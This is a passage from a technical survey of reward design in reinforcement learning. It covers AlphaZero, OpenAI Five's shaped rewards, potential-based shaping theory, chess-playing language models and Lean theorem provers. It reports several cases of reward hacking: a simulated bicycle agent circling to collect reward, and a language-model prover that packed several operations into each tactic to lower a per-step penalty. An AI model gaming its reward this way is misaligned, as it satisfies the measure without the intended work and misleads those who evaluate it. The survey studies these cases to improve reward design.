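where the sum runs over the possible moves a, and the last term keeps the network's weights θ small.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The search finds that B leads to better positions, so it visits A 20% of the time, B 75% and C 5%. The middle term then adjusts the network's raw scores for the moves in proportion to π − p, which is −0.40 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.05 for C. This correction compares all three moves at once and doesn't depend on who wins the game. The improved network then guides the next search, which provides better targets.

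The game still gives a single reward at the end, but the training signal now covers every move in every position. Training used 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, or about 2.9 billion positions counting repeats. The games were generated on 5,000 specialized chips. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours and later beat it by 28 wins to none.

The method depends on exact rules for simulating moves and on an opponent of equal strength. Search alone isn't enough when rewards are too far away. For example, *Go-Explore* (2019) notes that a classical form of Monte Carlo tree search scores 0 on Montezuma's Revenge.

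### OpenAI Five and hand-weighted partial credit

OpenAI took a different approach to Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 decisions for each hero. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a reward function that team members wrote from their knowledge of the game. These are some of its weights:

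| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining a unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero concerned |
| Gaining a unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero concerned |
| Dying | −1 | The hero concerned |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero concerned |
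| Each second in the wrong lane of the map | −0.15 | The hero concerned |

The weight for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience. The total reward for a kill is still positive, but the negative weight keeps it from becoming too large. Destroying a building gives partial credit. Two-thirds of the reward comes gradually as the building loses health, and the rest comes when it falls.

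Early in the game, 834 units of gold earn a hero slightly more reward than winning does. To keep such rewards in proportion, the system subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, so neither team gains if both collect gold at the same rate. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning or losing by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and would otherwise earn most of their reward late in the game. After 30 minutes, a barracks is worth 1.3 instead of 6.

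The third adjustment, "team spirit", shares rewards within the team. If a hero earns ρ_i and the team average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r_i = (1 − τ)ρ_i + τρ̄

OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the course of training. At first, each hero learned mainly from the results of its own actions, which made the updates less noisy. By the end, each hero learned only from the team's total reward.

In April 2019, after ten months of training, OpenAI Five beat the world champions 2–0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, with abandoned games counted as wins. Berner and colleagues call the additional rewards, given for more than winning or losing, important for successful training. But in a smaller experiment, a system rewarded only for winning or losing did better than they expected, reaching a TrueSkill rating of 155. On that scale, random play scores 0, a simple scripted program scores about 100,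 and the version that beat the champions scored 254.

The win-or-loss run needed far more experience than the version with partial credit. It played worse early in each game but learned to coordinate fights later on. OpenAI Five trained by self-play, with 80% of games against its latest version, so wins weren't rare. The main difficulty was probably credit assignment over thousands of decisions. The sparse run also counted rewards up to about an hour ahead instead of three minutes, so reward wasn't the only difference between the two runs. The comparison was too small to show whether win-or-loss rewards alone could eventually have produced a champion.

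The extra rewards also came with no guarantee that the best policy would still be the one that wins most. OpenAI loosely modelled them on potential-based shaping, which does have such a guarantee, but did not meet its conditions. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) uses similar rewards for a simpler strategy game and warns that an agent can earn more from other good behaviour than from winning. It gives 10 points for a win and 4 for each combat unit produced, so producing three units earns more than winning.

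### Language models learning chess

Recent studies have used chess to test whether graded rewards help language models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, gave three models of three to eight billion parameters a chess puzzle position and a list of legal moves. The models reasoned in words, chose a move and learned through GRPO. A binary reward was 1 for the puzzle's solution and 0 for any other move. A dense reward was the probability of winning after the move, estimated by a separate chess network.

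Each answer was a single move, so the binary and dense rewards were both given once per answer. The only difference was that the dense reward could take many values, so it could still score a reasonable move higher than a blunder when no answer in a group found the solution. Training with the binary reward failed completely for two of the three models, and the dense reward generally did better.

All the models still levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved, far below the 60–80% expected of human experts. The chess network that supplied the reward solves 95.4%, so the reward wasn't obviously the limit. Hwang and colleagues instead suspect that the models lacked chess knowledge. Before training, none of the models could correctly write out the board after one to five given moves, and even the best versions did little better than chance at choosing the better of two moves. Teaching two of the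 models from 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 produced fuller explanations but no better results after reinforcement learning.

Hwang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone may not be able to supply the missing knowledge. AlphaZero began with random play and only the rules, which shows that reinforcement learning can supply it in principle. But AlphaZero trained on billions of positions with targets from search, while the language models had 19,200 training examples and received one score per attempted move.

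In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) report evidence that prior knowledge matters. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model to predict the best chess move directly. Reinforcement learning then worked well, and their models overtook leading open reasoning models at chess. However, the model's written reasoning was often inconsistent with the move it chose. Training first on sequences of several moves instead gave similar playing strength, with more consistent reasoning and more stable reinforcement learning.

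*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found the same plateau in move quality with a model that reasons in internal states instead of words. Reinforcement learning still made illegal moves less common and eliminated false claims of checkmate. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) uses the game's feedback to grade the reasoning itself, by checking the model's statements about a position against the rules or a chess engine. For example, when the model predicts how play will continue, the first four moves carry weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so it gets more credit for matching the engine on earlier moves.

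## When can extra rewards be added without changing the goal?

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. At each moment, the program chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to lean. It first learned to balance, with a penalty for falling over as its only feedback. This took about 500 falls on average, according to Randløv (1998) in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*

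Next, the program had to ride to a goal. It got a reward for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. It learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because part of each circle led towards the goal and earned reward, while the rest brought no penalty. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way that doesn't achieve what the designer wanted.

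Reward shaping adds rewards to those of the original task to speed up learning. The bicycle's extra reward went wrong because it changed which behaviour scored best. A year later, *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) showed which extra rewards can never change the best behaviour.

### Rewarding changes in potential

Their method starts with a potential, Φ, a function that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. The bonus for moving from state s to state s' is

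F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is the weight of a reward that comes one step later. If γ = 1, the bonus is simply the rise in potential, so a move that lowers the potential costs as much as the reverse move earns. The theorem is that, for any Φ, the policies that are optimal with the bonus are exactly those that are optimal without it.

To prove it, add up the discounted bonuses over an attempt of T steps:

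[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

The sum "telescopes" because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end of the attempt, only −Φ(s_0) remains. That term depends on where the attempt started, not on the policy, so the bonus shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount without changing their order. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) points out that near-optimal policies therefore remain near-optimal. In a task that never ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded.

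Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any bonus on transitions that lacks this form will, in some task, make a suboptimal policy look best. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a particular task, but showing that requires knowledge of the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that giving a milestone bonus only once stops a learner from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which attempts score best. Bonuses given at every step are riskier, because they can favour attempts that put off finishing.

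### A loop that earns nothing extra

In a three-by-three grid, the start is in one corner and the goal is in the opposite corner, four moves away. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A lap around the two-by-two block in the starting corner takes two moves towards the goal and two moves away from it.

A naive bonus, like the one for the bicycle, gives 1 for each move closer to the goal and nothing for a move away. A potential-based bonus uses minus the distance to the goal as Φ, so Φ is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. The table compares the two bonuses using the discounted total for three behaviours.

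| Behaviour | No bonus | Naive bonus | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.73 | 4.17 | 4.73 |
| One lap, then to the goal | 0.48 | 4.63 | 4.48 |
| Laps forever | 0 | 5.52 | 4.00 |

With the naive bonus, circling forever earns a higher return than reaching the goal. The potential-based bonus adds −Φ(s_0) = 4 to every row, so going straight to the goal remains best by the same margin.

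The individual steps of a lap can still earn shaping reward. The four potential-based bonuses are 1.3, 1.2, −0.7 and −0.6, and their discounted sum is +1.38. But the lap also delays the remaining bonuses by four moves, which reduces their value from 4 to 0.9⁴ × 4 = 2.62, a loss of the same 1.38. No policy can raise its total by looping, but a cycle can generate shaping reward, contrary to a common statement that *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects. If γ = 1, the common statement is true, because the bonuses are +1, +1, −1 and −1 and the lap earns zero.

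### Limits of the guarantee

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an attempt can end, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses. That includes failures as well as the goal. If γ = 1, any other fixed value also works, because it adds the same constant to every attempt's total reward. If γ is below 1, a nonzero value counts for more in short attempts than in long ones, so it could change how they rank.

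The potential at the end is easy to overlook when the result is a finished product. *PhysEDA* (2026) trains a system to place components in an electronic circuit, and its end potential depends on the final layout, so the bonuses add up to a score for that layout. This score matches the original goal only as far as the potential agrees with the circuit simulator that supplies the real reward. *PhysEDA* uses a potential that correlates with that reward.

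The theorem also covers only the ranking of policies, not how quickly a learner will find the best one or which policy it will have when training stops. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, clarified this for Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state. Given the same experience, a learner with the bonus makes the same updates as one that gets no bonus but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. Most rules for choosing actions depend only on the differences between the estimates for a state, so under those rules the two learners also behave identically.

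In this setting, shaping only changes the learner's initial estimates, so a bad potential gives it a bad start. Wiewiora notes that a learner whose initial estimates are too low may need time exponential in the size of the task to reach the goal even once. If the estimates start too high and actions have predictable results, the learner needs only polynomial time, because untried actions look attractive until it tries them.

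### Choosing a potential

The ideal potential is the optimal value function, V*(s), the expected return from state s under the best policy. With this potential, the reward plus the bonus averages 0 for the best move in any state and less than 0 for every worse move. In the grid, V* is 0.9 two moves from the goal, 0.81 three moves away and 0.73 four moves away. From three moves away, a step forward scores 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 and a step back scores 0.9 × 0.73 − 0.81 = −0.15. The learner can find the best move by comparing these immediate scores, so it no longer has a credit assignment problem.

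In practice the potential Φ is a guess at V*, since anyone who already knew V* would not need to train. Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in a random direction 20% of the time. A move towards the goal makes about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so they set Φ to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. They also tested a potential half that size. In a second grid, the learner had to collect four flags in order, and Φ took account of how many it had collected. They report that such potentials can substantially reduce learning time.

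*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) asks how much experience a learner can save with a good guess, Ṽ, of each state's value. The learner uses Ṽ to direct its exploration, rather than adding F to the reward. It scales its bonuses for rarely tried actions by Ṽ and caps its estimate of each state's value at βṼ(s). The analysis assumes that V*(s) is at most βṼ(s) in every state, so the factor β limits how far Ṽ can fall below V*.

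The cap lets the learner rule out whole regions. If an action's immediate reward plus βṼ of the next state is clearly less than V* of the current state, the action can't be the best one, even on the most generous reading of the guess. After enough tries the learner stops choosing it, and it also stops visiting any state that it can reach only through such actions. Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by regret, the total reward lost over T attempts compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the main term of their upper limit on regret is

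Hβ Ṽ_max √(S_remain × A × T)

where H is the length of an attempt, Ṽ_max is the largest value of the guess, A is the number of actions and S_remain is the number of states that the guess can't rule out. Without shaping, the number of all states takes the place of S_remain. A further term, for the cost of ruling states out, grows only logarithmically with T.

If the start is in the middle of a maze and the guess rules out the half without the goal, S_remain is halved. The number of attempts needed to guarantee a given average loss from the main term is also halved. A guess that rules nothing out does not reduce this number, although it can still help by making the exploration bonuses smaller.

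Their simulations fit this account. Shaping helped a lot in a corridor that led both towards the goal and away from it, and less in a corridor with only one way to go. Moderate errors in the guess made little difference, but large ones slowed learning, especially in corridors, where few paths lead to the goal. The mazes were small, and the experimenters made Ṽ by distorting the true V*, so the results show how much an approximately correct guess helps, but not how to get one for a harder task.

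Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write rewards by hand and accept the risk of changing the goal, as OpenAI did with Dota 2.

### Partial credit for the finished attempt

Adding partial credit to the binary reward, as the pass-rate reward does, can change the goal, even though both rewards give full marks to a perfect program. Suppose three methods attempt a programming problem with ten tests. Method A always passes nine, method B passes all ten half the time and none otherwise, and method C always passes all ten.

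| Method | Average pass-rate reward | Average binary reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | 1 |

Training on the binary reward favours B over A. Switching to the pass rate adds 0.9 to A's average and nothing to B's or C's, so training then favours A over B. Potential-based shaping would have changed all three averages by the same amount, leaving their order unchanged.

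When γ = 1, potential-based bonuses add up to the final potential minus the initial potential. Suppose an agent writes a program and runs ten tests after each edit, and the potential Φ is the fraction of tests passed. As the program goes from passing none to passing four and then nine, the agent earns bonuses of 0.4 and 0.5. To guarantee that the bonuses don't change the goal, the potential must return to zero at the end, so the agent loses 0.9 when it submits the program, which cancels all the partial credit. Without that deduction, the bonuses add up to the pass rate.

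If the policy can learn method C, both rewards rank it first, and their disagreement about A and B affects only the intermediate stages of training. The disagreement affects the final result when the policy doesn't learn C, either because the problem is too hard for the model or because training ends too soon. In that case, A is useless to a user who needs every test to pass, however many attempts the user makes, while B produces at least one correct program in four attempts 94% of the time.

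Reducing the partial credit makes the conflict rarer but doesn't remove it. If an incomplete program earns only c times its pass rate, A averages 0.9c, and B scores higher once c is below 0.56. But if B succeeded only one time in ten, c would have to be below 0.11. For any c above zero, A still scores higher than a method whose full successes are rare enough.

### Why a summed bonus does nothing in GRPO

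Standard GRPO applies one advantage to a whole rollout, so potential-based bonuses have no effect if a designer adds them up over the rollout and includes the total in the rollout's reward.

Suppose two rollouts start from the same prompt and take three steps each, with γ = 1. Let Φ be the estimated chance of success, set to zero once the attempt is over. Φ is 0.4 at the prompt. It then goes to 0.6, 0.9 and 0 in the rollout that succeeds, and to 0.7, 0.2 and 0 in the one that fails.

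| Rollout | Bonus for step 1 | Bonus for step 2 | Bonus for step 3 | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Failure | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Both totals are −0.4 because both rollouts started from the same prompt. Subtracting the group's mean removes this shift, and the standard deviation doesn't change, so the advantages are the same as without the bonus. A group in which every attempt fails still produces no update. If the end potential is not zero, the total varies between rollouts, but then it is partial credit for the finished attempt and can change the goal.

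The bonus has an effect only if training gives different steps different credit. One way to do this is to credit each step with all the rewards and bonuses from that step onwards. These add up to the final reward minus Φ(s_t), which is the advantage used in generalized advantage estimation with λ = 1 and Φ as the value function. Subtracting Φ(s_t) doesn't change the average update.

Another way is to credit each step with only its own bonus. In the failed rollout, this penalizes the second step, where the estimated chance of success fell from 0.7 to 0.2, and still rewards the good first step. It also provides a signal when every rollout fails. Singh and colleagues gave this kind of credit to each of six segments of an answer, in addition to GRPO's usual advantage. *PGPO* (2026) does something similar for agents that act over several turns, estimating the potentials from groups of attempts.

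However, crediting each step separately loses the guarantee, because a step's credit no longer includes later deductions. If Φ is the fraction of tests passed, an edit that takes a program from passing none of ten tests to passing nine gets +0.9, even if its approach can never pass the tenth. The credit is right on average only if Φ is close to the policy's real chance of success.

Recent methods for language models tend to use the formula without meeting all the conditions. *TACO* (2026), which trains models to use tools, estimates its potential with a probe and applies the bonus through GRPO's group normalization, so it presents the theorem as an argument that the method is sound rather than as a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes its rewards for individual steps of a formal proof as an approximation to potential-based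 shaping.

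## How much feedback does a proof checker give?

A proof checker accepts or rejects a finished proof. It can also report which steps it accepted, where the first error occurred and which statements still need a proof. These reports reliably show whether a step is valid, but they give little information about whether it brings the proof closer to completion. Rewards for individual steps have brought only small gains in published tests. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, made much larger gains by training on millions of problems of varying difficulty.

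### A three-line proof

Lean is a programming language for stating theorems and writing proofs that a computer can check. In Lean, a goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for proving it. Tactics are commands that work on a goal, for example by simplifying an equation. Unlike a grader of proofs in ordinary language, Lean does not accept an argument just because it sounds plausible.

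*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces Lean's report on a short proof about the line y = −3x + 5. Moving the line down by 3 should give y = −3x + 2, so the theorem is that y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 for every x. The proof may use the assumption h, which defines y(x) as −3x + 5.

| Tactic | Effect | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | For every x, y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `intro x` | Takes an arbitrary x | y(x) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
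| `rw [h]` | Replaces y with its definition | (−3x + 5) − 3 = −3x + 2 |
| `ring` | Proves the equation by algebra | None |

A tactic can also split a goal into subgoals, all of which need proofs. For example, it can split "P and Q" into one subgoal for P and another for Q. Once no goals remain, Lean's kernel, the trusted core of the program, checks the complete proof.

This proof would fail without its second line, because `ring` doesn't use the assumption h. A binary reward would be 0, the same as for nonsense. But Lean would report that it had accepted `intro x` and show the equation left to prove.

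Counting the open goals is one way to turn such reports into partial credit. In this proof the count stays at 1 until the last line, so it shows no progress after the first two tactics, although both are useful. Splitting a goal, which is often necessary, raises the count.

### Valid steps that lead nowhere

Suppose the goal is to prove that 5 < 7. One valid method is to choose a third number and show that it lies between 5 and 7. If the prover chooses 10, the subgoals are 5 < 10 and 10 < 7. Lean accepts this step because the two subgoals together would imply the original goal, and it then accepts a proof of 5 < 10. One of the two subgoals is now closed, but the other is false, so this route cannot lead to a proof.

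Kim and Yun give a realistic example from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. The problem concerns functions f on the whole numbers that satisfy

f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all a and b. The task is to prove that f is either always zero or of the form f(z) = 2z + c. A model substituted nine pairs of small numbers for a and b, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Lean reported its first error there, since `omega` can't reason about an unknown function. All the earlier steps were valid, but a handful of special cases did little to prove a claim about every whole number.

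### TacticZero's rewards for subgoals

*TacticZero* (Wu, Walder and colleagues, 2021) rewarded work on subgoals directly. The program learned with REINFORCE in HOL4, another proof assistant, and had up to 50 steps to prove each theorem.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| A tactic creates new subgoals | 0.1 |
| A tactic solves a subgoal | 0.2 |
| Any other step | −0.1 |
| Proof of a theorem that the program proves more often than average | 5 |
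| Proof of any other theorem | 15 |
| No proof by the end of the attempt | −5 |

These small rewards are not potential-based, so they can favour behaviour that doesn't help finish a proof. Introducing the number 10 in the example above and then proving 5 < 10 would earn 0.3. Wu and colleagues included the penalty of −5 to make the program less likely to collect rewards for irrelevant progress.

A rough calculation shows why the penalty needed to be that large. With a discount factor of 0.99, an attempt that created new subgoals at all 50 steps would earn about 4 in small rewards, close to the 5 for proving an easy theorem. The penalty reduces its total to about 0.9. However, every failed attempt gets the same penalty, so it doesn't distinguish attempts that came close to a proof from those that only created subgoals.

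The trained program proved 132 of 268 unseen theorems with a limit of ten seconds each. Three conventional automatic provers proved 112 between them. The small rewards may not explain this result, because the study compared different search strategies but not different rewards. The program also had the help of its earlier proofs. Whenever it failed in training on a theorem it had proved before, it replayed one of its five most recent proofs of that theorem.

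### How AlphaProof learns

AlphaProof adapts AlphaZero's combination of search and learning to Lean. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe the following procedure:

1. **Translate problems into Lean.** A version of Google's language model Gemini turned about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with several translations of each problem. Even an inaccurate translation is a usable exercise, because AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove it.
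2. **Learn from human proofs.** A network with 3 billion parameters trained first on code and mathematical text, and then on about 300,000 examples of tactics from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
3. **Choose a problem.** A program called the matchmaker selects a statement and assigns either a proof or a disproof at random. It favours statements that are new or that AlphaProof solves only some of the time, and gives lower priority to those that it always or never solves.
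4. **Search for a proof.** The network suggests tactics for a goal and estimates how many more the proof will need. Lean runs the suggestions, and the system discards those that fail. The search then concentrates on the most promising of the resulting goals.
5. **Learn from successes.** The network trains on the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs, and on how many steps actually remained at each point. The system discards failed attempts.

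The reward is −1 for each tactic, with no bonus for finishing and no partial credit. The return from any point in a proof is therefore minus the number of tactics still needed, with one exception. When a tactic splits a goal, the return counts only the subgoal that takes longest. For example, if a tactic creates one subgoal that needs three more tactics and another that needs five, the return is

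−1 + min(−3, −5) = −6

Adding up both subgoals would give −9. Hubert and colleagues chose the minimum because it encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

This reward arrives at every step, but it is the same for every tactic, so it only favours short proofs. The information about success comes from Lean's binary verdict, which determines whether the network learns from an attempt.

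The graded signal comes from the network's own estimates. The search gives a goal that seems to need n more tactics a score of

γ^(n−1)

where γ is a discount factor. A goal that is one tactic away from a proof scores 1, and more distant goals score less. This makes it possible to compare unfinished proofs. A wrong estimate can waste search time, but it can't by itself make the network learn from a dead end, because training uses only proofs that Lean has verified.

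Results from a smaller prover built on the same principles suggest that these estimates may matter less than the rest of the method. In *REAP*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and tested it on MiniF2F, a benchmark of mathematics competition problems. The model solved 195 of the 244 test problems with its estimates and 193 with every estimate set to zero, although its proofs were then about 6% longer. The comparison covers only the final test, since the model used the estimates throughout training.

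Wang and colleagues also penalized the model by 1 for each tactic, and it partly learned to avoid the penalty. On 151 problems the model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the average proof shrank from 21.7 steps to 5.2, but the median tactic length grew from 19 characters to 66, and the median time Lean took to evaluate a tactic more than tripled. The model had become better at finding useful intermediate claims, but it also packed several operations into a single tactic, which lowered the penalty without reducing the work. The proofs were still valid, so this affected only the measure of length.

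### Easier problems in place of partial credit

If every attempt at a problem fails, AlphaProof has no proof to learn from. It can then use test-time reinforcement learning, which trains it further on variants of that problem.

Gemini writes many of the variants, including special cases, generalizations, analogous problems and intermediate results that might be useful. A separate program makes others by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. Promising variants serve as starting points for more, for up to 15 rounds, which yields hundreds of thousands per problem. AlphaProof trains on the variants and the original problem in the same way as before, and stops once it has proved the original.

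The variants help in much the same way as partial credit. Suppose a model never proves the original theorem but proves a special case once in ten attempts. The special case then regularly gives it a proof to learn from. If some of the same tactics work for slightly harder variants, the model starts to solve those too, and it may eventually prove the original.

This method varies the difficulty of the task rather than giving partial credit, and only a complete proof counts as a success. An attempt to prove 5 < 7 that only proves 5 < 10 therefore earns nothing. Producing and solving so many variants takes a lot of computation, and the variants may have little to do with the original problem.

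The table shows the share of problems solved with different amounts of computing. A TPU is one of Google's AI chips, and the Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Computing per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
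| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Training on variants solved many problems that search had not, but even the version that used less computing used 100 times as much as the longer search. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement a search with equal computing would have achieved. The benefit also varied by subject. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved more than 70% of the IMO problems in algebra and in number theory, but only 20% of those in combinatorics.

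At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems that did not involve geometry, after training for two to three days on variants of each. One was the hardest problem of the contest, which only five human contestants solved. Another DeepMind system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal.

### Learning from failed proofs

AlphaProof discards its failed attempts and Lean's feedback on them. Kim and Yun tested whether this kind of feedback could improve GRPO. Their main experiment used STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a whole proof at once. They trained it on 10,000 examples, with four attempts at each.

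Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The later tactics get the larger penalty even if Lean reports no errors in them, because they continue from an invalid proof. Kim and Yun call this rule first-error propagation.

A tactic's extra advantage is its score minus the share of the group's attempts that succeeded. The method adds this to the usual GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token. That token is normally part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, so it reflects the choice of how to continue the proof.

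The table shows the resulting advantages for two groups of four attempts, one with a single successful proof and one with none.

| Token | One success in four | No successes |
|---|---|---|
| First token of a tactic in a successful proof | 1.73 + 0.75 = +2.48 | – |
| First token of a tactic before the first error | −0.58 − 0.30 = −0.88 | −0.05 |
| First token of a tactic at or after the first error | −0.58 − 0.35 = −0.93 | −0.10 |
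| Any other token in a successful proof | +1.73 | – |
| Any other token in a failed proof | −0.58 | 0 |

In the first group, valid steps in failed proofs get nearly the same penalty as faulty ones. In the second group, ordinary GRPO would produce no update. The step scores do produce one, but because no step in a failed proof gets a positive score, the update only makes the attempted tactics less likely, and it penalizes those from the first error onwards more heavily.

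Kim and Yun measured how many problems the model solved in at least one of 64 attempts. The problems came from MiniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward used to train STP-Lean | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Final verdict only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Step scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Final verdict and step scores | 59.2% | 19.0% |

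Combining the final verdict with the step scores raised the MiniF2F score by 2.5 percentage points, or about six of the 244 problems. The final verdict alone accounted for 1.2 points, so the step scores added 1.3, or about three problems. Both MiniF2F scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, so a small real improvement is plausible. On ProofNet, there was no improvement with 64 attempts, but with 32, adding the step scores raised the result from 17.4% to 18.6%, or about two problems.

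Step scores alone did worse than the combination on both benchmarks. Kim and Yun suggest that step scores lack an overall objective, so the model settles too early on whatever scores well locally. The results were less clear for a second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. Adding step scores to the final verdict raised its results by 0.4 points on MiniF2F and 0.9 on ProofNet, but step scores alone did as well as the combination on MiniF2F.

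Only part of the gain came from knowing which steps Lean had accepted. In one variation, every tactic in a failed proof scored −0.1, so the scores didn't distinguish valid steps from faulty ones. STP-Lean still reached 58.7% on MiniF2F, 0.8 points more than with the final verdict alone. That improvement may have come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic, or from the updates in groups where every proof failed. Scoring valid and faulty steps differently added another 0.5 points on MiniF2F, and 0.9 on ProofNet.

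The placement of the credit mattered at least as much. The MiniF2F score fell to 57.8% when Kim and Yun applied the credit to every token of a tactic instead of only the first, and to 57.5% when they applied it to the last token. Both scores are slightly below the result for the final verdict alone. Dropping first-error propagation reduced the score to 58.2%.

This benefit takes little extra computation, since Lean already produces the reports while checking the proofs. However, Lean's time limit also affects the reward, because a correct proof that takes too long to check counts as a failure. Kim and Yun got their best overall results with a 15-second limit. A 5-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer to check.

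Ji and colleagues tried rewarding the quality of successful proofs. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, their model solved 68.4% of MiniF2F problems within 32 attempts. Adding a reward based on the number of tactics gave 69.2%, adding one for using powerful tactics gave 68.0%, and adding one for reducing the number of open goals gave 67.2%. None of these differed from the pass-or-fail result by more than three problems. Because the extra rewards applied only to proofs that had already passed, they provided no signal when every attempt failed.

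Lean's reports were more useful to the model as text. Ji and colleagues trained it to read the error message after a failed proof and write a corrected version. Its initial proofs solved 64.7% of MiniF2F problems, and one round of correction raised this to 68.4%. Part of that gain may come from having a second try, but an error message can identify the exact expression that caused the problem, which a single number can't.

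### Separate proofs for subgoals

A prover can treat a subgoal as a separate theorem instead of giving partial credit for it. It first outlines the proof as a series of intermediate claims, with Lean's placeholder `sorry` in place of each claim's proof. Lean can check that the claims together imply the original theorem before any of them has been proved. The prover then works on each claim separately.

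The model can keep each part it gets right, as with the lock whose display showed which switches were correct. If a proof depends on four claims, and each attempt at a claim independently has a one in ten chance of success, the model needs about 40 attempts on average, instead of 10,000 attempts at the whole proof. This assumes the outline is sound. If one claim is false, as 10 < 7 was, proving the others doesn't help.

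DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) used subgoal decomposition, which Ji and colleagues describe as an efficient way to solve complex problems and produce training data. But when they prompted models to divide problems into subgoals themselves, success rates were consistently low. Finding a good outline can be the hard part of a proof, and Lean can't check whether the claims in an outline will be easy to prove.

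DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 88.9% of MiniF2F but only 5.3% of the PutnamBench problems on which Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof. Provers have since improved quickly. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), several of them, including Aleph Prover and a system built on the language model DeepSeek V4, solved all 672 problems in the Lean version of PutnamBench in August and September 2026.

A perfect score doesn't show what the developers rewarded during training. In recent work that describes its methods in detail, the main requirement is still a complete proof. REAP's reinforcement learning, for example, uses only proofs that Lean has verified from beginning to end, and scores each step by how much of the proof remains.

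*IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, also grades progress during the search for a proof. A language model compares each new version of a proof with the previous one and scores the change from 0 for no progress to 1 for a complete proof, with 0.25 for a small but credible step. The model's instructions rule out credit for longer text or cosmetic changes and require it to check any apparent progress against Lean's report.

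## Does rewarding each passed test produce better code?

Unlike a proof checker, a test suite provides a ready-made partial score. Rewarding each passed test can speed up early training, but it doesn't reliably produce a better model than the binary reward, and it sometimes produces a worse one. Most tests are easy, so a program can pass many of them with a method that will never pass them all. One study reports clear gains from a training method that corrects for the number of easy tests, while another found that giving hard tests more weight made no difference.

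### Ways to score a failed program

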